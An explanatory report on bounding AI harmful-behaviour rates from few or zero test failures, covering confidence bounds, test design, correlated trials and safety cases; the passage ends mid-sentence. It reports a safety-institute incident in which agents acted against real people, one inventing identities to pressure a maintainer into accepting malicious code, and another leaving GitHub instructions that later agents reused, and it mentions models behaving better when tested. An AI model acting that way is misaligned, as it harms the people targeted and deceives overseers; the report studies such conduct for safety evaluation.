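# Bounding harmful-behavior rates from zero or few observed failures in AI model testing

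## What a test run without failures is asked to show

Bounding a harmful-behavior rate means working out how often an AI model could still fail in real use after it failed rarely or never in a test run. Developers face this problem whenever they release a model, because they count harmful outputs on a limited set of test prompts and the public then sends far more. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

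Suppose a developer runs 3,000 trials on a new chat model, each with one prompt and one response, and none of the responses is harmful. The developer plans to deploy the model for 10 million queries. What can the developer claim about harmful responses to those queries?

### A clean run and a rate of zero

The tempting answer is that the model does not produce the harmful output. But plenty of models that do produce it would pass the same test. If a model fails once in 10,000 responses on average, 3,000 independent trials will turn up no failure about 74% of the time. The same model would go on to produce about 1,000 harmful outputs in 10 million queries. Other failure rates give the following picture:

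| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials show no failure | Average number of harmful outputs in 10 million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.97% | 1 |

These figures assume that the test prompts perfectly represent real queries, so the test's only flaw is its size. Jones and colleagues deliberately make the same assumption. Users may send kinds of queries that the testers never tried, but even when both sets of queries come from the same source, deployment can reveal failures that testing missed because it involves more attempts. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a brake cable that has a low probability of snapping. It may never snap in testing, but some cable will snap once the manufacturer has sold enough cars.

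A larger test is more likely to reveal a rare failure, but that likelihood rises slowly with the number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, tabulates the chance that a model with a given failure rate passes with no observed failures. At a true rate of one in 10,000, that chance is 81.1% for 2,100 trials, the size of the largest of eight test suites in the paper, and 60.7% for 5,000. At one in 100,000, it is 36.8% even for 100,000 trials.

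The clean run is still useful evidence, as Kaur also argues. If the model failed once in 100 responses, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be below one in a trillion, so the developer can safely rule out a rate that high. The usual way to report this is with an upper confidence bound, which is calculated to fall below the true rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. For 3,000 clean trials, a shortcut called the rule of three gives a bound of about one in 1,000, which is the top row of the table. Every rate listed below it is compatible with what the developer saw.

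### Trials, graders and distributions

The harmful-behavior rate, written p, is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated distribution and judged by a stated grader, shows the behavior. As Kaur points out, an observed rate depends on the model and on how testers try to elicit the harm, the scoring rule, the threat they have in mind and the sampling method. A change in any of these can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

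A trial is one unit of testing that either shows the harmful behavior or does not. It can be a single response, a prompt with several responses, a conversation, or an agent run, in which the model works through a longer task with tools. In this report, n is the number of test trials, k is the number of failures among them, and N is the number of queries in deployment. In the running example, each trial is one response to a freshly drawn prompt, with n = 3,000, k = 0 and N = 10 million.

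A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues call a prompt's probability of producing the behavior its elicitation probability. In the running example, p is the average of these probabilities over all the prompts that might come up. A p of one in 10,000 could mean that every prompt carries a one-in-10,000 risk, or that one prompt in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never do.

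A single harmless response is therefore weak evidence that the prompt is safe. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, without any trick to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always picking the most likely next word, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

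Some of that rise could come from the grader. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag about 63% of safe requests at least once when each request is sampled 10,000 times. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that this judge has a lower error rate, at least on that model's answers, but even a lower rate can matter with samples this large.

The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues used a model that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A cut-off of 0.5 would have counted all of those answers and possibly more. In one test, Jones and colleagues searched for a keyword, so a response to a question about making chlorine gas counted as useful if it contained the word "bleach". *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference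 via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways: harmful outputs only, then also any output that is not a refusal, then also gibberish. Widening the definition can raise the failure rate but never lower it, and the projected number of failures in deployment rises with the rate. A report of no harmful output in 3,000 trials is therefore incomplete unless the developer states who or what graded the outputs and what counted as harmful.

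Finally, p depends on where the trials come from. The test distribution is the population of inputs and conditions from which the testers draw their trials, and the deployment distribution is the population from which real queries come. Conditions include the instructions that a business customer adds, the tools that the model can use, the length of the session, and the user's persistence. A bound computed from tests applies to p under the test distribution, but the developer cares about p under the deployment distribution.

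OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access and, among other remedies, built new evaluations from those failures. It now recommends that an evaluation match real deployment runs in length as well as in kind.

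### One query or ten million

With p defined, a developer can make two kinds of claim. A per-query claim is about the probability that a single deployment query leads to harm, for example, "the chance that the next response is harmful is below one in 1,000." A per-deployment claim is about all N queries together and may give the expected number of harmful outputs or the chance of at least one.

A person deciding whether to use the model once may care only about the per-query claim. A developer or regulator is responsible for the whole deployment. A failure rate of one in 1,000 may sound negligible for one query, but it would produce about 10,000 harmful outputs over 10 million queries.

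The two forms of the per-deployment claim, the expected number of harmful outputs and the chance of at least one, are also easy to confuse. They are close only when the expected number is far below one. If p is one in 10 million, the expected number in the running example is exactly one, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some deployments of that size would have none and others two or three. Angell and colleagues, in a footnote to their paper, treat the two quantities as roughly equal when the expected number is one.

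The quantity to bound depends on the harm. If the model occasionally gives a rude reply or a slightly wrong recipe, the developer wants to keep the total down, and 100 cases in 10 million may be acceptable. For the high-stakes risks that Jones and colleagues describe, "where even a single failure can be catastrophic", the relevant quantity is the chance of at least one failure.

These cases require very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the developer wants no more than a 1% chance of any such event in 10 million queries. If queries fail independently, p must be at most about one in a billion. The clean run of 3,000 trials supports an upper bound of one in 1,000, which is a million times too high.

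Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators set lower acceptable probabilities for more severe outcomes, as aviation authorities already do. They also suggest a way to move a harm from the intolerable class to the tolerable one. Car makers accept that a brake cable will sometimes snap because the other brakes still work. Similarly, a developer can arrange its systems so that several must fail together before anything terrible happens, for instance by having other models monitor the outputs. A single harmful output is then a tolerable fault, though the developer still has to count such faults and keep them rare. The arrangement protects only against independent faults, so the developer must also show that the model and its monitors are unlikely to fail at the same time.

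### Where a bound sits in a safety case

Developers increasingly want to place such test results inside a larger argument called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines this as a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case starts from an objective, such as a maximum level of risk, breaks it down into smaller claims that together imply it, and supports each claim with evidence such as test results. It also specifies the system, deployment and conditions to which the argument applies. A safety case sketch is a published outline of such an argument, with hypothetical details or missing evidence, that shows what a full case would need. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) promotes sketches because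 it thinks full cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than today's, and it accepts that their writers will have to guess many details. Published examples include *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) and a set by Anthropic on models that might sabotage their own evaluations.

A failure-rate bound sits near the bottom of this structure. The record of the 3,000 trials is evidence for a claim such as "under test conditions, fewer than one response in 1,000 contains usable instructions for a weapon." The objective at the top may be quite different. Buhl, Sett and colleagues give the example of keeping the probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million per year. To connect the two, the developer also needs to claim that the grader recognizes usable instructions, that the tests resemble real use, that the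 number of people who ask will stay below some limit, and that only a certain share of harmful outputs leads to injury.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes a rough way to fill part of this gap, by multiplying the failure rate on a benchmark by how common the real-world conditions for harm are and by how severe each harm is. Current safety benchmarks report only the failure rate, so even with a very tight bound on p, researchers have to estimate the other two factors from deployment data and expert assessment.

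Even the companies that use the term treat complete safety cases as a goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as "an aspirational north star" and said it was hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

### Four questions, in order

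Anyone who derives a bound from a test run, or judges someone else's, must answer four questions. The order matters because a later answer can invalidate an earlier one.

1. **What does the arithmetic give?** The inputs are n, k and a confidence level. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% bound is about one in 1,000.
2. **What counts as a trial?** The arithmetic takes the trials to be independent. If the developer wrote 30 prompts and reworded each of them 100 times, the 3,000 responses hold less information than 3,000 unrelated prompts would give. Kaur's example is an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the previous reply: that expert has run one trial.
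3. **Do the tests resemble deployment?** Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two distributions, a clean test run puts no upper limit at all on the failure rate in deployment, since the failures may lie in a region that the tests almost never reach. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it creates the same problem, even when the prompts look right.
4. **What follows for N queries?** Multiplying the bound by 10 million gives 10,000 harmful outputs, the average if the true rate sits exactly at the bound. The chance of at least one harmful output calls for a different formula, and that formula takes the rate to be constant and the failures independent. Clymer and colleagues consider this model too simple for catastrophic risks, partly because a developer who catches a failed attempt at something catastrophic will probably step in before the next one, by tightening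 controls or withdrawing the system.

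## Computing the upper bound from zero or few failures

To bound the failure rate after a clean run, a developer looks for the highest rate at which a clean run would still be reasonably likely. If a trial fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. That chance shrinks as p grows. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which it has shrunk to 5%:

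(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the exact bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 clean trials, 0.05^(1/3,000) is 0.999002, so the bound is 0.000998, or one in 1,002.

The rule of three comes from taking logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation is always slightly higher than the exact bound, which makes it conservative. At n = 20 it gives 15% where the exact bound is 14%, and at n = 3,000 it is only 0.2% larger than the exact bound. For 99% confidence, ln 0.01 = −4.605 replaces ln 0.05, and the bound becomes 4.6/n, or about 1 in 650 after 3,000 trials with no failures.

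The rule of three comes from medical statistics. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) credits it to a 1981 note by Louis and to *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983), which gave doctors the rule in its usual wording. One example in the 1983 article compares two contrast agents, substances that make tissue show up on a scan. The established agent is known to cause a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Showing that the new agent is at least as safe would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction. A developer who wants to claim that a new model fails no more often than its predecessor has the same problem.

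In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to a patient losing a limb or dying. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

### When the test finds a few failures

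The formula usually taught in statistics courses, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate, does not work with zero or few failures. With no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, so the bound is also zero. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997) warn in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events is small or zero* that the common approximations do not apply. With one failure, the formula gives about 2.6/n, which is lower than the 3/n that the exact method gives for no failures.

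The Clopper-Pearson bound avoids this by extending the reasoning for a clean run. It uses the chance of seeing k failures or fewer, and the bound is the value of p at which that chance equals 5%. For two failures, the equation is:

(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) + [n(n − 1)/2] p² (1 − p)^(n−2) = 0.05

The three terms are the chances of zero, one and two failures. No simple formula gives p, but any spreadsheet can find it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, write the bound as a percentile of the beta distribution, a standard family of curves for unknown probabilities. In Excel, BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k) returns the bound.

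For small rates the answer is close to a fixed number divided by n:

| Failures (k) | 95%, one-sided | That bound for n = 3,000 | 95%, two-sided | 99%, one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1 in 1,000 | 3.69/n | 4.61/n |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 1 in 630 | 5.57/n | 6.64/n |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1 in 480 | 7.22/n | 8.41/n |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1 in 390 | 8.77/n | 10.05/n |
| 4 | 9.15/n | 1 in 330 | 10.24/n | 11.60/n |

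If two of the 3,000 responses in the running example had been harmful, the observed rate would be one in 1,500 and the bound would be 6.30/3,000 = 0.21%, or about one in 480. A model with a true failure rate of 0.21% would produce no failures in 3,000 trials 0.18% of the time, exactly one 1.16% of the time, and exactly two 3.65% of the time. These add up to 5%, apart from rounding, which confirms the bound.

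The bound is about three times the observed rate here, and 2.3 times with four failures. The ratio shrinks as failures accumulate because chance has a larger relative effect on a count of one or two than on a larger count.

The bound falls slightly with each clean trial and jumps with each failure. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) plot this for one prompt sampled repeatedly at two temperatures, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. They saw no harmful outputs at the lower temperature and four at the higher one, where the interval jumped abruptly. The first failure raises the numerator from 3.00 to 4.74, so a developer needs 58% more trials in total to return to the same bound.

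Kaur works through an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The grader judged the model's response more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. The one-sided column above gives a smaller upper bound of 2.8% (9.15/328) from the same data.

### One-sided, two-sided and Hoeffding bounds

Kaur's 3.09% is the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Someone who only wants to claim that the rate is low doesn't need the lower limit and can allow the full 5% chance of error at the upper one.

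With no failures, the lower limit is zero and cannot be wrong, but many authors keep the two-sided convention anyway. Nazeri and colleagues do so, as does a University of York note, *single event*. The upper limit is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), about 3.7/n, or one in 810 for 3,000 clean trials. Eypasch and colleagues also report a 95% confidence interval but use 0.05 instead of 0.025. The label therefore does not show which convention an author followed, but for a clean run, the reported bound multiplied by n is close to 3.0 if the bound is one-sided and 3.7 if it is two-sided.

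That choice changes the bound by less than a quarter. Using Hoeffding's inequality, a common tool in machine learning, loosens it far more. The Hoeffding bound is the observed rate plus √(ln(1/0.05)/(2n)). For 3,000 trials with no failures, it is √(2.996/6,000), or 2.2%, which is 22 times the exact bound of 0.1%.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1, so its margin must be wide enough to cover scores that vary a lot. Pass-or-fail results with very few failures vary little, but the formula doesn't take this into account. The margin is also proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. To reach a bound of one in 1,000, a developer would need about 1.5 million clean trials instead of 2,995.

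Zhou and Wang had this problem with simulated data for a detector that declines to answer when its risk score is too high. They had 200 examples for setting the detector's threshold and wanted to certify an error rate of at most 10%, using a stricter confidence level because they searched over many thresholds. Hoeffding required 380 examples without an error, so even a perfect detector could not have been certified with 200, whereas Clopper-Pearson required 73.

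Anyone who finds a Hoeffding bound on pass-or-fail data can therefore recompute the bound from n and k, and the data will usually support a much stronger claim. Hoeffding is also valid for graded scores, where Clopper-Pearson does not apply, such as when the claim is about the average of a grader's scores between 0 and 1. Even for graded scores, Zhou and Wang found that a newer method, the betting bound, was tighter. In a separate simulation with a true rate of 10% and 200 trials, the average upper bounds were 14.3% for Clopper-Pearson, 15.6% for the betting bound and 18.7% for Hoeffding.

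### Planning the size of a test

Before a test, a developer can turn the formula round and ask how many clean trials a target rate requires:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or about 3/p

Rounded up, this gives 299 trials for a target of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%, matching Kaur's table. The running example required a rate of one in a billion for a catastrophic harm, and demonstrating that rate would take 3 billion trials without a failure.

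A test of this size usually rejects models that miss the target, but it also rejects many that meet it. A model whose true failure rate exactly equals the target passes only 5% of the time, as the developer intended. A model with a tenth of that rate still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. A model would need a rate nearly 60 times lower than the target to have a 95% chance of passing.

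Allowing a few failures in a longer test helps. From the table of numerators, up to four failures in about 9,150 trials also support a bound of one in 1,000. The two plans treat a model at the target the same way but differ for better models:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with no failures in 2,995 trials | Chance of passing with at most four failures in 9,150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the target) | 5% | 5% |
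| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 52% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 99.7% |

A developer who expects the model to be only a few times better than the target should plan the longer test. The clean-run plan requires less testing if the model is likely to be far better than that, or if a single failure would rule out deployment anyway.

The developer has to choose the plan before seeing results. Suppose the developer starts with 2,995 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 4,742 trials, hoping to pass with one failure in total. Each bound is correct on its own, but the model now has two chances to pass. If its true rate is one in 1,000, the chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension raises it more.

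Retraining and retesting the model after each failed test causes a similar problem. If the retraining changes nothing and the true rate stays at one in 1,000, a developer who runs ten fresh tests of 2,995 trials each has a 40% chance of seeing no failures in at least one of them. Readers of the final result need to know how many attempts came before it.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more prompts than bounding one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate. For a single model, 299 prompts with no failures are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on its rate.

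### How large existing test suites are

Kaur's paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, applies these formulas to eight public evaluation suites. These are the figures for five of them:

| Suite | Items (n) | 95% upper bound after no failures | Chance that a model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.19% (1 in 84) | 78% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.95% (1 in 105) | 73% |
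| HarmBench | 400 | 0.75% (1 in 134) | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 59% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 0.14% (1 in 701) | 12% |

Kaur reports the bounds for AdvBench and SafetyBench, and both agree with the exact formula. The same formula gives the other three bounds. All of these bounds assume that every item is an independent trial, so they are too low for any suite with many similar prompts.

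The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to measure how often a model refuses needlessly, and SafetyBench tests safety knowledge with multiple-choice questions. A perfect score on either would not bound the rate of harmful outputs, so the table shows only how strong a bound a test of each size could give.

Kaur considers most of these suites large enough for a kind of harm that occurs in 1% of responses. If the harm occurs in one response in 10,000, a developer that sees no failures on AdvBench can still claim only an upper bound of one in 174. Kaur recommends publishing that bound instead of just stating that no harmful outputs appeared. This requires no new data, since anyone who ran the test already has n and k. Yet across nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of both failures and trials, which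 people outside the company need to compute a bound.

### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% in the running example describes how often, over many test runs, the method gives an upper bound at or above the true failure rate, counting runs that find failures. The calculation does not support the claim that there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

If 1,000 developers each test a model on 3,000 trials, and every model has a true failure rate of 1.1 in 1,000, about 37 of the models will pass without a failure. Their developers will report an upper bound of 1 in 1,000, which is below the true rate. The other developers will see at least one failure and correctly report a bound of about 1.6 in 1,000 or higher. The bound is therefore wrong in about 3.7% of all runs, which is within the method's 5% allowance, even though it is wrong in every run without a failure.

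Suppose instead that every model fails once in 100,000 responses. Every bound is then correct, because the lowest bound 3,000 trials can produce is one in 1,002, which is above the true rate. How much to trust a run with no failures therefore depends on what kinds of models developers are testing, and neither n nor k contains that information.

Bayesian statistics can give the probability that the harmful-behavior rate, p, is below a given value. It requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over p that describes what someone believed before the test. The usual prior is uniform, treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean trials, the probability that p exceeds some value x is then (1 − x)^(n+1). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n+1). This equals the ordinary bound with one extra clean trial, and for 3,000 trials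 the two are practically identical. Someone who accepts the uniform prior can say after 3,000 clean trials that the rate is below one in 1,000 with 95% probability.

But a uniform prior is hard to accept for a rare harm. It gives even odds that the model fails on more than half of all trials, which hardly anyone would believe about a model close to release. Winkler and colleagues also show that other supposedly neutral priors lead to different answers. The popular Jeffreys prior puts more weight near 0 and 100%. A run with no failures rules out the upper end, so the posterior is concentrated near zero and the bound falls to about 1.9/n, or one in 1,560 for 3,000 trials. More extreme priors of the same kind can push the bound arbitrarily close to zero. In the contrast-agent example, the bound could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which "noninformative" prior the analyst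 picked.

The choice of prior strongly affects the bound when the data contain no failures, though it would make little difference with a few thousand. Winkler and colleagues therefore conclude that analysts should build the prior from real information about the risk. For a developer without such information, the ordinary bound at least has a guarantee that does not depend on a prior.

Winkler and colleagues also point out that a high bound is not always the cautious choice. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a disorder that affects one child in 250,000. The screening program had previously produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no positives. She certainly has the disorder if the test's false-positive rate is zero, but the probability is below 2% if the rate is at the rule-of-three bound of 3/13,000. Using the supposedly conservative bound would therefore make her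 result look like a false alarm. A developer could make the same mistake with a monitor that flags harmful outputs, because a high estimate of its false-alarm rate makes a real warning easier to dismiss.

### Several kinds of harm at once

Developers usually test for more than one kind of harm. Suppose the grader checks each of the 3,000 responses for 10 kinds, and the developer wants an upper bound for each kind with no observed failures. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be much higher.

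The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the categories. With M categories, each bound uses an error allowance of 0.05/M, and the rule of three becomes

ln(M/0.05)/n

All the bounds then hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence, even if the kinds of harm tend to occur together. The correction raises each bound only slowly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of categories. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the bound rises from one in 1,000 for one category to about one in 570 for 10 categories and one in 390 for 100. For a category with failures, the developer can use the Clopper-Pearson bound with the same reduced allowance.

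M has to include every category that the developer tested, including those with failures. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, warn against correcting only for the categories with no failures. Suppose 100 kinds of harm occur independently, each at a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. On average, about one of them will show no failures in 3,000 trials, by luck. If exactly one does and the developer corrects for only that category, the developer will falsely claim that its rate is below one in 1,000. Across all possible outcomes, correcting only for the categories with no failures produces a false claim about two-thirds of the time. The full correction for 100 categories gives a bound of about 2.5 in 1,000, which is above the true rate.

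The full correction is usually stricter than necessary because it allows for the possibility that every category shows no failures. Colombi and colleagues derive tighter bounds from the pattern of counts across all categories, but they prove that no method can remove the logarithmic penalty in general.

The developer needs no correction if all the categories are clean on the same 3,000 responses and the developer decided in advance to make a claim only after a completely clean run. The developer can then count any of the harms as a failure and treat the run as a single test with k = 0. The rate of harm of any kind is below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and the rate of each particular kind cannot be higher than that. A developer who would have reported the clean categories even if others had failures still needs the correction.

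Combining separate bounds can also overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose the developer tests 10 kinds of request on 3,000 separate prompts each, and all 30,000 responses are harmless. If real users send the 10 kinds equally often, averaging the 10 bounds gives an overall rate of at most one in 1,000. Treating all 30,000 prompts as one sample gives a bound of 3/30,000, or one in 10,000.

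## Deciding what counts as one trial

Until now, the running example has consisted of 3,000 unrelated prompts with one response each. Developers rarely build test sets that way. Suppose instead that the team wrote 120 templates for harmful requests, worded each template in five ways, and sampled five responses to each wording. That gives 600 prompts and 3,000 responses, all of them harmless. The bound now depends on what the developer counts:

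| Unit | Clean trials | 95% upper bound | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Share of responses that are harmful |
| Prompt | 600 | 1 in 200 | Share of prompts with at least one harmful response in five |
| Template | 120 | 1 in 41 | Share of templates with at least one harmful response in 25 |

The bound of one in 1,000 holds only if all 3,000 responses are independent, while the bound of one in 41 requires only that the 120 templates be independent of each other. The one-in-41 bound also applies to the share of harmful responses, because that share can't be higher than the share of templates with at least one harmful response. A developer can therefore use it without knowing how similar the responses within a template are.

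For a chatbot that people use in long sessions, the natural unit is often the conversation, because each reply depends on what came before. If the 3,000 responses came from 150 conversations of 20 replies each, the developer has 150 trials and an upper bound of 2% on the share of conversations that turn harmful. To project that rate onto deployment, the developer must multiply it by the number of conversations, not replies.

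### Four prompts out of 328

The Claude 2 result from the previous section, 4 flagged prompts out of 328, shows how a published figure can mix two units. According to Kaur, the same passage of the model card says Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt. The grader therefore scored 1,640 responses, but the count of four refers to prompts.

Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response. Kaur points out that this rate can't be calculated from the card, which omits the number of harmful responses. If a single harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced 4 to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the 1,640 responses. Treating the result as 4 failures in 1,640 trials would assume the lowest rate without evidence.

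According to Kaur, the card also mentions that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. Almost all the other prompts produced no flagged response, so five responses to one prompt are clearly not five independent trials here.

### Ten agent runs out of 122

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It ran seven models 122 times in total and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it.

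Dividing 19 by 122 gives an average number of actions per run, which is not a probability, since one run can contain many actions. Counting runs gives a proper rate, but the result depends on which runs and which outcomes count:

| What counts as a failure | Runs | Failures | Observed share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned action, all models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Unsanctioned action, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
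| Unsanctioned action, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 13% |
| Unsanctioned action, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |
| Real-world harm that AISI could identify | 122 | 0 | 0% | 2.4% |

The figure for all models mostly reflects how many of the 122 runs AISI gave to Mythos 5, so it doesn't describe any single model. The bounds in the table use the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires independent runs, but these runs were not independent. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The report also says that one agent, which it does not identify, left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. Some of the 10 failed runs may therefore have failed only because of an earlier one.

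This makes the bounds hard to interpret. The 122 runs carry less information than 122 independent runs would, and the published figures do not show how much less. At the extreme, someone could argue that all the runs formed one connected trial, which failed, and a single failed trial gives an upper bound of 100%. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behavior is in other settings.

### A red-team campaign as one trial

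Red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, often adapt each attempt to the model's last reply. Kaur counts a whole campaign of this kind as one trial, however many prompts it contains. To get a second trial, the testers have to start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. The AISI runs don't count as separate trials under this rule because something was carried over between them.

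Counting each campaign as one trial leaves very small samples. After five independent campaigns without a success, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%. But a failed campaign can still be strong evidence if the testers know how well their method works. In Kaur's example, a procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unsafe one. Ordinary test prompts would need to produce about 4,400 clean responses to favor a harmful-response rate of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by the same factor.

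If the procedure also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the same failure is only 1.5 times as likely with an acceptable model as with an unacceptable one, and even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure of the better procedure. A high success rate alone therefore does not show that a test is good. Kaur recommends measuring the success rate on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result.

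### Correlated trials and the effective sample size

In most test sets, related responses are partly correlated, somewhere between completely independent and always identical. The intra-cluster correlation, written ρ, measures where they fall in that range. A cluster is a group of related trials, such as all the responses to one template. For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the chance that a second response from a cluster is harmful, given that the first one is.

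Suppose each cluster consists of repeated responses to one prompt. If every prompt carries the same small risk, ρ is 0, and sampling a prompt again gives as much information as testing a new one. Repeat samples add no information when ρ is 1, which happens if a few prompts always fail and the rest never do.

The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials per cluster. The design effect is the variance of the observed failure rate divided by what it would be if all trials were independent. Each trial is correlated with the m − 1 others in its cluster, and each of those correlations adds ρ to this ratio. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information.

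In the example with 120 templates, m is 25. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the 3,000 responses carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. Other values show how quickly the information disappears:

| Design of 3,000 trials | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 prompts, 5 responses each | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2,140 |
| 600 prompts, 5 responses each | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1,000 |
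| 120 templates, 25 responses each | 0.1 | 3.4 | 880 |
| 30 prompts, 100 rewordings each | 0.1 | 10.9 | 275 |
| 30 prompts, 100 rewordings each | 0.5 | 50.5 | 59 |

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. The Claude 2 prompt that disrupted the model about half the time suggests that ρ can be much higher for repeated responses to one prompt, although a single prompt is weak evidence.

With a fixed budget, a developer should usually write more templates instead of sampling the same ones more often. The exception is a test of whether specific prompts ever produce harm, which needs many samples of each prompt.

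### Why not put 880 into the formula?

Kaur advises against replacing 3,000 with 880 in the Clopper-Pearson formula, which would give an upper bound of about one in 290. Clopper-Pearson is exact for a whole number of independent trials, but the effective sample size is only an approximation based on variance. A spreadsheet can compute a bound from 882.4 trials, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies to it. If the run contains failures, the analyst also has to decide how to shrink k, which the formula doesn't specify.

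Kaur recommends the beta-binomial model instead. It gives each template its own failure probability, drawn from a beta distribution whose average is p and whose spread depends on ρ. The chance that all m responses to one template are harmless is then:

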